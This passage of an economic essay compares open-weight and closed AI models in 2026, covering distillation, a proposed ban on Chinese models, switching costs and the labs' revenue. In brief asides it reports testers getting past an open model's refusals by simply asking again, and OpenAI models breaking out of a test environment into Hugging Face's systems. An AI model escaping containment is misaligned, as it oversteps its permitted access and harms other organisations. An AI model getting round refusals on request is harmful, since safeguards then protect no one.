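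The formula gives the chance of a mistake, which is higher than the chance of failure. If the copying model could recover from half its mistakes, its chance of failure over 100 steps would be 39% rather than 63%. A competitor can also use a stronger model for more than imitation. According to Anthropic, DeepSeek used Claude to grade answers for reinforcement learning. A model trained this way learns from its own mistakes, so the argument about imitation doesn't apply to that part of its training.

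The test results are inconclusive. GLM-5.2 stalled in the long simulated attack, which fits Taboga's argument about copied models, but nobody has shown that GLM-5.2 is a copy, and it may instead have lacked the hacking skill for the next step. K3 scored 88.3 on a test of multi-step work at a computer terminal, almost level with GPT-5.6 Sol at 88.8.

Closed labs can make their models harder to copy by hiding the reasoning a model does before it answers, because that reasoning is especially useful for training. Anthropic says that DeepSeek asked Claude to write out the reasoning behind finished answers, and that Moonshot tried to reconstruct Claude's reasoning. *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models* (Zhou, 2026) reports that in October 2026 Anthropic restricted users' ability to edit earlier parts of a conversation, which made such reasoning harder to extract.

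### The proposal to ban Chinese models

Four days after K3's launch on 16 July, Axios' *The secret Trump administration battle to fight Chinese AI* (2026) reported that officials were reviving efforts to keep American companies from using Chinese models. In 2025 the administration had considered several methods, including putting Chinese labs on the Commerce Department's Entity List, which would effectively cut off Americans' access unless they had a licence. It had also considered an order allowing companies to host Chinese models only if they guaranteed security and accepted liability for breaches. Officials who wanted to avoid stifling innovation had blocked these plans, but some of those officials had since left the White House.

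A ban could not recall copies people had already downloaded, and Tom's Hardware's *Trump administration reportedly reviving push to ban Chinese AI models* described a ban as nearly impossible to enforce. It could still have raised the prices closed labs could charge, because large companies and cloud hosts would probably have obeyed it. In the insurer example, if a ban removed an open model that gets 93% of claims right and left one that gets 85% right, the most the closed lab could charge would rise from $1.00 to $3.40 per claim.

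Accounts differ on what the closed labs wanted. Axios' *OpenAI and Anthropic unite against open models* reported that both were warning policymakers about the risks of powerful open-weight models. The *New York Times*, as summarised in The Decoder's *Silicon Valley’s rift over open source pushes back contemplated White House bans*, reported that both had also pushed for restrictions on Chinese rivals, citing national security. OpenAI said that Chinese progress was "not an argument against openness" and called for a national framework for evaluating new models. Anthropic said it had never advocated a ban on open-weight models, though that would not rule out seeking measures to hold back the Chinese labs that make the best ones.

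### The open letter and Anthropic's reply

On 24 July, Nvidia, Microsoft, Meta, IBM, Dell, Palantir, Hugging Face and 18 other organisations published an open letter, *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026). They argued that open weights increase competition, assure customers that they won't become locked into one provider, and let businesses use AI without paying frontier prices for every task. They acknowledged that nobody can control a model after its release, but argued that defenders against cyberattacks need models as capable as the attackers'. They asked the government to avoid "premature restrictions" on open models and to deal with unlawful copying through targeted laws that don't restrict ordinary distillation.

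Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia and 24 other companies sign open-weights letter* (2026) said that none of the first signatories sold access to a closed frontier model. That was nearly true, although Meta had started charging developers for the closed Muse Spark that month. Google and OpenAI, which do sell closed models, signed over the following weekend. By 3 August, Microsoft's copy of the letter listed more than 270 companies and organisations, including Amazon and SpaceX but not Anthropic.

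OpenAI gave up little by signing, because it had already released some open-weight models and the letter left room for action against Chinese labs that copied closed models unlawfully. The split between the signatories and Anthropic is therefore weaker evidence of what each company wanted from the government than it might seem.

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, replied in a company statement on 27 July. He called open-weight models without dangerous capabilities "a public good" and agreed that they increase competition for some uses. His two main fears were that an authoritarian government would build AI more powerful than America's, which it could do without releasing any weights, and that criminals or terrorists would use a powerful model for cyberattacks or biological weapons. Stopping American businesses from using Chinese models would not prevent either.

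Amodei asked instead for three policies:

- Stop selling powerful chips and chipmaking equipment to China, and crack down on smuggling.
- Deter industrial-scale distillation.
- Require safety tests for all sufficiently capable models, open and closed.

The first two policies would slow Chinese labs directly and so lengthen the lag. Testing would apply to everyone, but it could affect open models more, because the developer of a closed model that fails a test can block dangerous requests and monitor users. A developer that publishes weights can't do this once other people have copies. If the three policies had lengthened the lag from four months to six, the lab with the $1 billion model could have broken even on a third less revenue each month.

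### Commercial interests and safety

Each side could accuse the other of protecting its profits. David Sacks, an outside adviser to the White House, wrote that the leading closed labs wanted the government to "eliminate their open-source competition". Nvidia sells more chips when more companies run models, and Amodei's first request would limit where the company could sell them. Christopher Padilla, a former Commerce Department official, told the *New York Times* that the dispute was mainly about money and market power.

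But we can't tell who was right from their motives, because the same delay can serve both profit and safety. While free models catch up, closed labs can charge a premium, and defenders can use the best closed models to find and fix weaknesses before attackers get similar abilities without safeguards. This is why AISI describes the lag as preparation time. A policy that lengthens the lag may enrich Anthropic and also give hospitals more time to secure their computers.

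There is good evidence that open models can be dangerous. In October 2026 Epoch AI reported that GLM 5.3 could use Firefox security fixes that were public but had not yet reached users to build working attacks for about $1,000 each. Safeguards barely hindered AISI's tests of open models. DeepSeek V4-Pro refused a few tasks, but the testers got round the refusals by asking again.

The signatories' best evidence came from an attack that July. Axios' *Big Tech lines up in support of open-weight AI* reported that OpenAI models broke out of a test environment and into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts open models. When Hugging Face tried to analyse the attack, commercial closed models refused to help on security grounds, so it used open models on its own machines. This shows that a defender can need an open model and that a closed model can cause serious harm. A closed lab could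 remove that need by refusing trusted defenders less often, although they would then depend on the lab's approval.

The balance between attackers and defenders may differ by field. A software company can sometimes repair a flaw within days, so giving everyone the same tools might help defenders as much as attackers. Amodei's example was a pandemic virus, against which vaccines and treatments could take years. He thought such questions should be decided case by case, using safety tests, which is more convincing than the letter's suggestion that openness may generally make AI safer. But his approach would give whoever ran the tests great influence over which free models could compete.

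### From a ban to limits on chips

The ban did not happen. After protests from the technology industry, the administration turned to making American models more competitive, according to the *New York Times*. In August the White House adopted a voluntary scheme for reviewing closed models before release. Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026) reported that the scheme did not restrict open models after release and left policy on Chinese models unsettled. Zhou found in mid-October that the government had still not put Chinese open-model developers on the Entity List over distillation, although procurement bans limited the use of their models.

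In November the Commerce Department introduced a rule to limit Chinese labs' use of advanced computers in other countries, which existing American export controls still allowed. Meanwhile, OpenAI and Anthropic tightened their defences against distillation. The Information's *Chinese AI Firms Confront Dire Future as U.S. Tightens Access to Chips* described the two together as an attack on methods Chinese developers had long relied on. By December 2026, Amodei's first two requests had therefore made much more progress than the ban he opposed.

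The Chinese lab Zhipu, also known as Z.ai, had planned to release GLM-5.5 in November but might delay it until 2027, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. Limits on Advanced AI Computing Could Delay Z.AI and Moonshot AI* (2026). Moonshot, another Chinese lab, usually leaves six months between major releases but expected to need 12 or more if it lost all access to computers abroad, according to The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026).

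If a lab released free models less often, its newest one would be further behind the frontier on average, even if each were as close at release as before. For example, if a lab's models are always four months behind when they come out and it releases one every six months, its newest model is ten months behind just before the next arrives, and seven months behind on average. With 12 months between releases, the average rises to ten. Customers can switch among several labs' free models, so the lag they face would grow by less than this unless the other labs slowed down too.

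American developers could fill part of the gap, since the export controls don't restrict their access to chips. Meta's free models could overtake the Chinese ones if Chinese releases stopped for long enough. The lag would then depend partly on how far Meta chose to keep its free models behind its paid ones.

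## What keeps customers with one provider

Some customers stay with a closed lab even when a free model can do the same work for less. Switching takes time and may go wrong, so the lab can charge extra to customers who want to avoid it.

### How a seller profits from switching costs

A customer faces switching costs when changing sellers would mean repeating an investment, such as learning a program or setting up a company's payments at a bank (Klemperer, 2005, *Network Effects and Switching Costs*).

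The simplest model in the standard survey, *Coordination and Lock-In* (Farrell and Klemperer, 2006), has two identical sellers and a customer who buys once this year and once next year. Suppose serving the customer costs $100,000 a year and changing sellers would cost the customer $30,000. In the second year, the seller that already has the customer can charge almost $130,000, because switching to a rival that charges $100,000 would cost the customer $130,000 in total. Both sellers expect this, so in the first year they bid the price down to $70,000 to win the customer. The customer pays $200,000 over the two years, the same as if switching were free.

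In this model, the early discount exactly offsets the later premium. Farrell and Klemperer think switching costs are more likely to raise prices overall in practice. Customers who expect to pay more later are less attracted by a low price today, so sellers gain less by offering one. Each seller may also concentrate on its own customers and do little to attract its rivals' customers.

For a service that customers use every month, the seller can spread the premium over the whole period. If we ignore interest, Farrell and Klemperer's formula for a market with steady custom comes to

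monthly premium = switching cost / expected months of use

If switching providers would cost a customer $200,000, and the customer expects to need the service for two more years, its current lab can charge about $8,300 a month above serving cost. The lab can also add whatever extra the customer would pay for a better model.

A lab that sells to everyone from one price list can't raise prices for locked-in customers without also putting off new ones. Klemperer describes a "fat-cat" effect, in which sellers with many existing customers keep prices high, which lets newcomers undercut them. But in a market growing as fast as AI, sellers have more to gain from new customers, which pushes prices down. The labs' price cuts in 2026 therefore don't rule out strong lock-in.

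### When moving pays for itself

Suppose a company could save $35,000 a month by moving its customer-service software from a closed model to an open one. If the move costs $200,000, it pays for itself in 5.7 months. Software that makes models interchangeable could cut the cost to $20,000, and the move would then pay for itself in about 17 days. The table shows one possible breakdown of these costs. A gateway is software that takes requests in one format and passes them to any one of many models.

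| Work | Unprepared company | Company with a gateway and automatic tests |
|---|---|---|
| Connecting the new model | $60,000 | $2,000 |
| Rewriting prompts | $50,000 | $8,000 |
| Testing | $70,000 | $5,000 |
| Security and legal review | $20,000 | $5,000 |
| Total | $200,000 | $20,000 |

A gateway alone would reduce the total switching cost only to $142,000, because the company would still have to test whether the new model did the work properly. The savings from switching would cover that cost in about four months. With both a gateway and tests already in place, the most its lab could charge for lock-in over two years would fall from about $8,300 a month to about $830.

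Falling prices can also discourage switching. If the closed lab cuts its price three months after the switch and the saving shrinks from $35,000 a month to $5,000, the unprepared company will need 22 months in total to recover its $200,000. A manager who expects such a cut may reasonably wait, even though the company is overpaying now.

Farrell and Klemperer distinguish learning costs, which a customer incurs once, from transaction costs, which it incurs every time it switches. Much of the $70,000 for testing is a learning cost, because a company can reuse the tests to judge the next model or decide whether to return to the old one. The first switch is therefore usually the most expensive.

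### Consumers

Someone who has used ChatGPT or Claude for a year has a long conversation history, and the assistant may have stored notes about their work and preferences. Taboga counts both as reasons people stay. Open weights do little to change this, because the notes are stored in the app, not in the model's weights. Being able to copy the notes, which are ordinary text, helps more. In late 2025 Anthropic introduced ways to import memories from other assistants into Claude and to export memories from it. Old conversations are harder to move in a useful form.

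Switching AI assistants costs a consumer little, but it usually saves little too. If switching takes two hours that someone values at $50 in total, and the new assistant costs $5 a month less, they would break even only after ten months, and many people wouldn't bother.

A free model also can't undercut an assistant that people already use for free. SemiAnalysis' *DeepSeek Debrief 128 Days Later* reported that traffic to DeepSeek's app jumped after R1's release in January 2025, but that its market share later declined and visits to its website fell below their level at the release. The figures miss much of DeepSeek's use in China. Elsewhere, people evidently found it easy to try a new assistant, but they could keep their old one while doing so.

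### Developers and subscriptions

For individual programmers, much of the cost of switching comes from how the labs sell subscriptions. A heavy user gets far more from a Claude subscription than from spending the same amount on the API. But Anthropic's *Legal and compliance* reserves subscription logins for Anthropic's own apps and requires developers of other products to use API keys.

Some harnesses had got round this. OpenCode, for example, identified itself to Anthropic's servers as Claude Code, so programmers could use it with their Claude subscriptions. In early 2026 Anthropic blocked such tools, and one of its engineers, Thariq Shihipar, blamed the technical problems they caused, according to VentureBeat's *Anthropic cracks down on unauthorized Claude usage by third party harnesses*. OpenAI, by contrast, let subscribers use their Codex plans in OpenCode and two other harnesses around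 February, according to *Anthropic's Third-Party Claude Crackdown*. In March Anthropic made legal demands, and OpenCode removed its support for Claude subscriptions.

On 4 April Anthropic began charging subscribers separately for using Claude through other companies' harnesses. It told them by email that tools such as OpenClaw, an open-source agent, would "draw from extra usage instead of from your subscription", according to InfoWorld's *Anthropic cuts OpenClaw access from Claude subscriptions, offers credits to ease transition* (2026). Anthropic bills extra usage by the token. If a $100 monthly plan included work that would cost $400 at API prices, a programmer would pay $300 a month more to do all of that work in another harness.

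Cost explains Anthropic's block on tools that disguised themselves better than technical problems do, because an agent that runs unattended can use up an allowance that most people would leave partly unused. Technical problems may have been a reason for the block, but they don't explain why Anthropic would accept the same tools at a higher price. The rule also gives programmers a reason to get used to Claude Code. But it may have driven some away, since a programmer attached to OpenCode could keep it, and still pay a flat rate, by switching from Claude to OpenAI's models.

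Anthropic loosened the tie in October, when it began giving Max subscribers $100 or $200 of API credit a month, depending on their plan, and teams up to $500, according to 新智元's *Claude突然白送500刀* (2026). Subscribers can spend the credit in any tool that accepts a Claude API key, but not on interactive sessions in Claude Code. On Opus 5.5, $100 pays for about 28 of the 100-step coding tasks described earlier. The credit is rather like a frequent-flyer scheme, one of Klemperer's examples of a switching cost, because it can be spent only on Claude and subscribers who leave stop receiving it.

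Programmers can also keep the harness and change the model. The Information's *Developers Find Ways to Use Claude Code Without Anthropic Models* reported that some were running Claude Code with cheaper models, including OpenAI's. If companies kept Claude Code after swapping the model, as PitchBook's analysts say they would, Anthropic would still lose the token sales. Open weights make such swaps easier because no single company can decide which harnesses may use them.

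### Prompts, tests and permissions

A company that builds a product on a model adjusts the instructions it gives the model until the model follows them reliably. Another model may respond to the same instructions differently, so the company has to revise and test them again if it switches.

Lindy, which makes an assistant that manages email and calendars, spent more on Anthropic's models than on its payroll of over two dozen people, its chief executive, Flo Crivello, said in NPR's *American AI is expensive. Some startups are turning to cheap Chinese models* (2026). Crivello said that Lindy had moved all its traffic to DeepSeek V4, which was ten times cheaper. *Migrating from Claude to DeepSeek*, by Škvorc, a Lindy engineer, describes a partial move. Lindy moved most of the traffic for which it chose the model, including some that had been going to Google's Gemini, but customers could still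 select Claude Sonnet. Costs on the traffic it moved fell by about 90%.

Changing the model's name in the software was easy. Lindy first replayed real tasks on several open models, then automatically revised its prompts until DeepSeek scored about as well as the old models. Next it switched a small share of users, including its own staff, and gradually added more. It also monitored for several weeks whether people used the assistant less, since slightly disappointed users may gradually stop using it without complaining.

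The caution was justified, because an earlier candidate, Kimi K2.5, did well on the replayed tasks but badly with real users, one of whom compared the change to brain surgery. Lindy also found that the same open model could score differently at different hosts, perhaps because some had compressed the weights to save memory. Customers who switch hosts may therefore not get quite the same product, and the cheapest hosts may be selling a slightly worse one.

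Crivello said he would return to Claude if Anthropic cut its prices, according to The Decoder's *AI startup Lindy ditched Claude entirely for Deepseek*. Lindy already has the tests, so going back should be easier than leaving was. Lindy no longer depends on Claude, and it isn't as dependent on DeepSeek as it was on Claude.

Harvey, which sells AI tools to lawyers, had an even stronger reason to switch models. Constantin (2026) reports in *AI model costs are pushing startups towards cheaper open weights* that Harvey's gross margin fell from about 50% to minus 50% by June 2026 because of model costs, then turned positive after it built its own model on Kimi K3. At minus 50%, Harvey was spending $1.50 for every dollar it took in. Moonshot released K3's weights in late July and Constantin wrote on 21 September, so the change took about two months at most, unless Harvey had prepared for it with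 earlier models.

Other companies stay with closed models because they prefer them. Jon Gordner, who runs the start-up Comment.io, told NPR that a cheaper model wasn't worth it if his team had to spend two or three weeks fixing its mistakes. Comment.io was only weeks old, so it can't have had many old prompts or contracts that made switching difficult. Gordner also thought that Anthropic and OpenAI were selling subscriptions at a loss to hook customers, and he planned to look at open models when the discounts ended. Selling at a loss to hook customers fits Farrell and Klemperer's model, except that the labs will never earn back the discounts if customers like Gordner leave as soon as prices rise.

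Agents add to the work of switching providers, since a company has to decide which files, passwords and systems each agent may use and which actions need a person's approval. It may also build the agent into the automated process that tests and releases its software. Most of these settings belong to the harness and the company's own systems, so a company that changes the model but keeps the harness can keep most of them. It should still check that the new model behaves safely with the same access.

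### Contracts and guarantees

Large firms often negotiate volume discounts. Suppose a lab takes 25% off a company's whole bill if the company buys at least $1 million of tokens a year at list price. The company buys $1.2 million of tokens at list price and pays $900,000. An open model could do a third of this work for $100,000. But if the company moves that third, its purchases from the lab fall below $1 million and it loses the discount. It then pays the lab $800,000 and spends $100,000 on the open model, for the same total as before.

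An open model can't help a customer much until such a contract ends, but it lets the customer credibly threaten to leave at renewal. Forrester's *Anthropic's Proposed IPO Will Change The Economics Of Enterprise AI* advised buyers in June 2026 to resist long-term contracts and plan for several models. Forrester also expected that Anthropic might buy software companies, build Claude into their products and block other models. A business using that software could then come to depend on Claude without having chosen it.

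Taboga argues that many hospitals, banks and public bodies care more about legal and security guarantees, which model weights alone don't provide, than about the model's ability. A cloud company that hosts an open model can offer some of these guarantees, and most of these customers already have a contract with a cloud company.

Kulp (2026), in *Companies kick the tires on open-weight models amid AI cost crunches*, found that open-weight models were still far from the norm in business but were more popular in highly regulated industries. A bank that runs its own model can keep customers' records in-house. According to Gradient Flow's *Your AI bill is a tax on scale*, it also avoids unannounced changes in the model's behaviour, which can cause problems with auditors. Open weights can therefore free a bank with its own engineers from relying on a lab's guarantees, but they help a small clinic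 without engineers much less.

### Using several providers

Many companies now use several providers at once, which is called multi-homing. In a 2025 survey by the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz, 37% of enterprises ran five or more models (Falconer, 2026, *Open-weight AI models are getting cheaper and better*). Fewer than 37% may be able to switch easily, because some of the five models may come from the same lab, and a company that uses one model for coding and another for customer service may find each hard to replace.

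Gateways make it easier to compare models on the same work. The OpenRouter marketplace acts as a gateway, and LiteLLM is routing software that lets a company direct its own traffic. According to Gergely in *The Pulse*, AT&T reported that after it adopted LiteLLM, the cost of some advanced tasks fell by as much as 56% and quality fell by 2%. Its programmers kept using the best closed models to write difficult code and sent simpler work, such as summarising code, to open models.

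Uber tests the available models every week on examples of its own work. A code review costs at most $0.30 on the open models it uses, compared with $0.50 on the cheapest frontier model and $2.50 on the most expensive. Its cost per AI session fell by 52%, partly because of open models and partly because Uber requested less reasoning, cached more text and shortened long conversations, none of which required changing provider.

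A lab has less power over customers like these because they can move one task at a time. If Anthropic raises a price, AT&T can send a few more kinds of work elsewhere the same week without threatening to leave altogether. But easy switching doesn't guarantee that customers will choose open models. Taboga cites a study of OpenRouter in mid-2025, when users were still buying mostly closed models even though switching took very little effort. They must have been paying largely for quality, reliability or familiarity.

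### Self-hosting creates its own lock-in

A company that runs an open model on its own servers no longer depends on a lab, but it has to invest in chips, staff and software that suit its chosen model. Revolut, a European digital bank, uses 56 of Nvidia's B200 chips to serve GLM 5.3 to about 2,000 engineers. Its head of AI operations, David Abitbol, said this cost about a tenth of what Revolut had been paying Anthropic and OpenAI, according to AI Engineer's *Shipping like a startup, regulated like a bank* (2026). The engineers could keep their preferred harnesses, and Revolut still used frontier models for exceptional tasks.

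Making the system usable took skilled work. During the migration, engineers waited an average of about 14 seconds for an answer to begin. Revolut's team reduced this to under two seconds on the same chips, partly by fitting the model's memory use to the length of the requests engineers sent. Some of this tuning would carry over to another model, but Revolut would have to redo some of it. Revolut also has to monitor the system, limit what its agents can do and investigate problems.

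The chips are a fixed cost. At the $3 per chip-hour in the earlier hosting example, 56 of them would cost about $123,000 a month, or $61 per engineer, however little the engineers used them. If half the engineers went back to Claude, the cost for each remaining engineer would double. A company that has bought its chips, or committed to renting them for several years, may keep using them even after a hosted model becomes the better choice.

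Abitbol put Revolut's average cost at about $0.30 per million tokens. If that average includes text re-read from the cache, the 100-step coding task would cost about $3.03 on Revolut's servers, compared with $3.58 on Opus 5.5 and $1.79 on GPT-6.1 Sol. If it covers only new text, the task would cost Revolut about $0.06. Revolut compared its costs with an earlier bill, and Anthropic and OpenAI have since cut their prices. A company deciding now should therefore compare self-hosting with current prices, including those of companies that host the same open model.

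Fine-tuning creates a similar dependence. Pinterest fine-tunes open models on its own data, and its chief executive, William Ready, told investors that they outperformed closed models for Pinterest's purposes at less than 8% of the cost, Gergely reports. When a better open model comes out, Pinterest can reuse its data and tests but has to repeat the training, so it may stay with an older model for a while, much as a company with carefully tuned prompts does.

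But nobody can exploit this kind of lock-in by raising the price. The developer of GLM 5.3 can't charge Revolut more for the copy it already has. It can stop publishing new versions, though, or publish them under a stricter licence, and Revolut would then have to choose between keeping an ageing model and migrating again.

### What a lab learns from its users

When people use a closed model, its lab can record what they asked, how the model answered and what happened next. If a programmer undoes the model's edit, or someone asks the same question again in different words, the answer was probably poor. Taboga argues that labs get this information as a by-product of serving customers, and that rivals can't buy it or easily reproduce it.

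A lab can use these records to train its models. When people choose between two answers, the lab can use their choices to train a second model to predict which answers people will prefer, then train its main model to produce answers that the second model scores highly. Clusters of failures show which tasks the main model needs more training on. Heavy use also reveals rare faults. If a fault occurs once in 100,000 tasks, a lab that handles ten million tasks a day will see it about 100 times a day, while one that handles 10,000 will see it about once every ten days.

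A lab with many users can improve its model faster by learning from their records, and then keep customers because the model is better. This resembles what Farrell and Klemperer call a network effect, where a product becomes more useful to each person as more people use it. The records don't lock in any particular customer, since someone who leaves Claude loses nothing personal when Anthropic stops learning from them.

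A lab can learn only a limited amount this way. Business contracts often forbid it to train on customers' text. Some customers also see the lab as a possible competitor. One software executive told Kulp that open models appealed to him partly because they avoided the risk of a lab launching a rival product. The Information has reported that Nvidia, Palantir and Booz Allen restricted their use of Anthropic over concerns about data.

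The developer of an open-weight model misses much of this information because it sees only the requests that come through its own service. If that service handles a fifth of all use, the developer will take five times as long to notice a rare fault. Meta recovers some of this information by offering a discount to customers who share their data. Moonshot's delay in releasing Kimi K3's weights had a similar effect, since everyone who used the model in its first days had to go through Moonshot.

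Distillation gives rivals only part of what a closed lab learns. They can collect answers from the lab's model, but they have to make up most of the questions themselves, and they don't find out whether real customers accepted an answer or had to correct it.

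## Whether customers and profits have moved

Usage data from the OpenRouter marketplace show closed labs selling more each month while losing share to free models, which is possible because the whole market is growing so fast. The labs' financial accounts are a better guide to whether free models have cost them money.

### What OpenRouter's customers bought in 2025

Nagle and Yue (2025), in *The Latent Role of Open Models in the AI Economy*, recorded how many tokens each model on OpenRouter processed each day from May to September 2025 and what each host charged. Open models processed an average of 20.67% of the tokens but brought in only 4.18% of the revenue.

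Price explains the difference. Averaged by use, open models cost 15.66% as much as closed ones, so a closed token cost about six times as much as an open one. At that ratio, open models' share of revenue should be about

(0.207 × 0.157) / (0.207 × 0.157 + 0.793) = 3.9%

which is close to the measured figure. Summaries of the study have muddled this ratio. MIT Sloan reports that open models are 87% cheaper to run, which would make closed ones about eight times as expensive. Taboga gives the ratio as six but quotes average prices of $1.86 and $0.23, which are eight times apart. The two ratios presumably come from different ways of averaging. Six is the better one for estimating spending, because it gives the most weight to the models people use most.

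Nagle and Yue also looked for closed models that were "dominated", meaning that an open model was cheaper and scored higher. If everyone using a dominated model had switched, OpenRouter's customers would have saved between $104 million and $146 million in 2025, or 57 to 80% of what they spent. For the whole market, their preferred estimate of the savings is $24.8 billion a year, with a range of $20.1 billion to $48.3 billion.

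Some of that $24.8 billion bought things that test scores don't measure, such as reliability. Nagle and Yue accept this and treat the sum as the value customers place on everything besides price and scores.

The $24.8 billion saving also depends on a doubtful estimate of the market's size. Menlo Ventures, an investor in both OpenRouter and Anthropic, estimated that customers would spend $35.1 billion in 2025. In one week of September, Anthropic took 62% of the money that the ten leading developers' models brought in on OpenRouter. With the same share of a $35.1 billion market, it would have earned about $21.8 billion that year. The research firm Sacra, citing Anthropic's stock market filing, puts its actual revenue from all products at $4.585 billion. Either the market was much smaller than Menlo estimated, which would shrink the saving, or OpenRouter's customers buy a very different mix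 of models from everyone else, which would make their savings a poor guide to the rest of the market.

### The swing to open models in 2026

Taboga used later OpenRouter data to follow the closed models of Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI.

| Week beginning | All models (trillion tokens) | Four labs' closed models (trillion tokens) | Four labs' share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 January 2025 | 0.53 | 0.34 | 64% |
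| 19 January 2026 | 7.49 | 4.61 | 62% |
| 20 July 2026 | 58.00 | 13.19 | 23% |

The four labs' share barely changed in the year after DeepSeek R1, then fell sharply over six months, but the number of tokens their models processed rose 39-fold over the whole period. These shares are not directly comparable with Nagle and Yue's, because Taboga's figures for models outside the four labs include closed models from other companies, such as Alibaba.

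The last week in the table began four days after Kimi K3's launch, when many people were trying it out, but the swing lasted beyond the launch period. Mozilla found that in August, eight of the ten models that processed the most tokens on OpenRouter had open weights, and that Chinese companies had built seven of those eight.

Nagle and Yue put OpenRouter at just under 1% of spending on model use, and they think it attracts people who are keen to try alternatives. Its data exclude ChatGPT and Claude subscriptions, companies that buy directly from a lab, and open models that companies run on their own machines, as Revolut does. They also exclude customers who buy Claude through the marketplaces of Amazon, Google and Microsoft, which account for more than 40% of Anthropic's revenue, according to Strauss and O'Reilly (2026) in *Anthropic Needs to Disclose Its Tokenomics Before Its IPO*.

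A share of tokens also differs from a share of requests or spending. The 100-step coding task described earlier takes 100 requests and about 10 million tokens. Sorting 100 short emails takes as many requests but might use only 100,000 tokens. Mozilla reports that Google's models received the most requests on OpenRouter for 51 weeks, until DeepSeek overtook them on 3 August 2026. In one of those weeks, in September 2025, OpenRouter users spent less than a third as much on Google's models as on Anthropic's.

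The four labs therefore probably received much more than 23% of the spending in July 2026. If their tokens still cost six times as much as everyone else's, they received about 64% of it. If competition had reduced the ratio to three, they received about 47%. Sacra's *Chinese models drive OpenRouter growth* notes that OpenRouter keeps roughly 5% of what customers spend, so it earns less per token as they move to cheaper models.

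### What developers say they use

Mozilla and the research firm SlashData surveyed developers in 2026 and found that 79% used open models and 71% used closed ones. Half used both, 29% used only open models and 21% used only closed ones. Those three groups add up to 100%, so the figures leave out developers who used no models.

The survey counts people, so someone who runs a small free model on a laptop counts as much as someone who manages a million-dollar Claude budget. Open models also reached production 12 percentage points less often than closed ones, where production means live use in a product or system. When asked about obstacles to using open models, 27% of developers named computing costs, 26% security, privacy or compliance, and 24% maintenance. Only 17% said the models weren't good enough. Developers who had given up on open models were more likely than current users to complain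 about the work of running them, but no more likely to complain about cost or compliance.

Mozilla campaigns for open-source software, so it has an interest in showing that open models are popular, though it also published the production gap. Andreessen Horowitz also has an interest in the results of its 2025 survey on how many models enterprises use, because it has invested in OpenRouter, which earns more when companies use many models.

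### What the labs earned

By June 2026 some companies were complaining about their Claude bills. Matt Rogers, who runs the food-waste company Mill, told Axios (*Anthropic faces AI spending backlash before IPO*, 2026) that the risk of businesses switching to cheaper models was "existential and, frankly, escalating". Accounts for July to September are the best available check on whether businesses had begun to switch.

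Anthropic applied on 26 October to list its shares, with its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), and added third-quarter results a week later. OpenAI is still private, but it shared some figures with investors. 金融界's *OpenAI季度营收暴增近50%至百亿美元，但亏损仍在扩大* (2026) reports them, citing the *Wall Street Journal*. In the table, OpenAI's second-quarter revenue and Anthropic's adjusted profits are calculated from the margins each company reported.

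| | Anthropic, April–June | Anthropic, July–September | OpenAI, April–June | OpenAI, July–September |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Revenue | $11.6 billion | $17.0 billion | About $6.7 billion | $10.0 billion |
| Adjusted operating profit or loss | About $2.2 billion profit | About $2.5 billion profit | $10.1 billion loss | $10.9 billion loss |
| Adjusted margin | 19% | 15% | −150% | −109% |

The adjusted figures leave out share-based pay, which cost OpenAI another $2.6 billion in the third quarter. Anthropic's also leave out charges for matching employees' charitable donations. Nolan (2026) reports in *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* that, with everything included, Anthropic went from an operating profit of $974 million to a loss of $567 million.

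The two companies have also calculated revenue differently, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI Q3 revenue soars nearly 50% to US$10 billion* (2026). The choice of method can greatly change reported revenue when other companies resell a model. If a cloud company sells $100 of access and keeps $20, a lab could report either $100 of revenue and a $20 expense or just $80 of revenue. Strauss and O'Reilly complain that Anthropic doesn't disclose how much it pays each cloud company. Growth rates are safer to compare than totals, provided that neither company changed its method between the two quarters.

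The two labs' combined revenue grew by about 47% in three months, a period that included the launch of Kimi K3 and several price cuts. Customers as a group were not abandoning closed models. But Anthropic's growth slowed from 144% in the second quarter to 47% in the third, and the amount of revenue it added fell from $6.8 billion to $5.4 billion.

*Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026) attributes the slowdown to users' dislike of several versions of Opus, data-retention rules that put some users off Fable, and the impressive quality of OpenAI's Astra. OpenAI's results support this explanation. Its growth rebounded as demand picked up for its newer models and business products, according to The Information's *OpenAI Revenue Jumps to $10 Billion in Third Quarter*. Some of the revenue Anthropic missed may therefore have gone to another closed lab. Open models could have taken some too,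 since Lindy and Revolut were among the customers that moved work to them, but the reports don't show where departing customers went.

Revenue after September is harder to judge. Sacra estimates that Anthropic's annual run rate rose from $65 billion in July to $80 billion at the end of October, which would mean sales kept growing after the September price cuts. Run rates can mislead, though. Landymore (2026) writes in *OpenAI Is Sustaining Enormous Losses* that OpenAI reported a run rate of about $50 billion in October, $20 billion less than it had told investors a month earlier.

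### Looking for weaker pricing power

If free models had weakened the labs' pricing power, we would expect revenue to grow more slowly than usage, discounts to increase, existing customers to spend less, and serving costs to take up a larger share of revenue.

There is some evidence of the first two. Anthropic said in its amended filing that contractual discounts and lower prices on new model versions reduced revenue by about $600 million between the second and third quarters. Without that reduction, revenue would have grown by 52% instead of 47%. Revenue grew by $1.4 billion less in the third quarter than in the second, and the $600 million accounts for less than half of that difference.

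The third quarter was too early to show the full effect of the price cuts. Anthropic launched the cheaper Opus 5.5 on 22 September, so the quarter included only about nine days of sales at the new price. It didn't cut Fable's headline price until November. If use doesn't rise enough to compensate, the loss will appear in the fourth-quarter accounts.

Rijo (2026), in *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute*, reports that Anthropic's net revenue retention was about 900%, which means that the customers it had a year earlier were now spending about nine times as much in total. Anthropic also had more than 1,900 customers that had each spent over $1 million in the past 12 months.

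This is strong evidence that customers haven't left in large numbers, but it doesn't show that they are locked in. They may have found more work for Claude. A company could also spend nine times as much on Claude while sending even more new work to open models, which would resemble what happened on OpenRouter.

More than 80% of Anthropic's revenue comes from models no more than six months old, according to *Anthropic's S-1 in seven charts* (Azhar, 2026). The figure would probably be high even if free models didn't exist, because Anthropic replaces its models every few months and customers usually move to the new version. It is also what we would expect if a lab could charge a premium only until free models caught up, which takes about four months on the general indexes.

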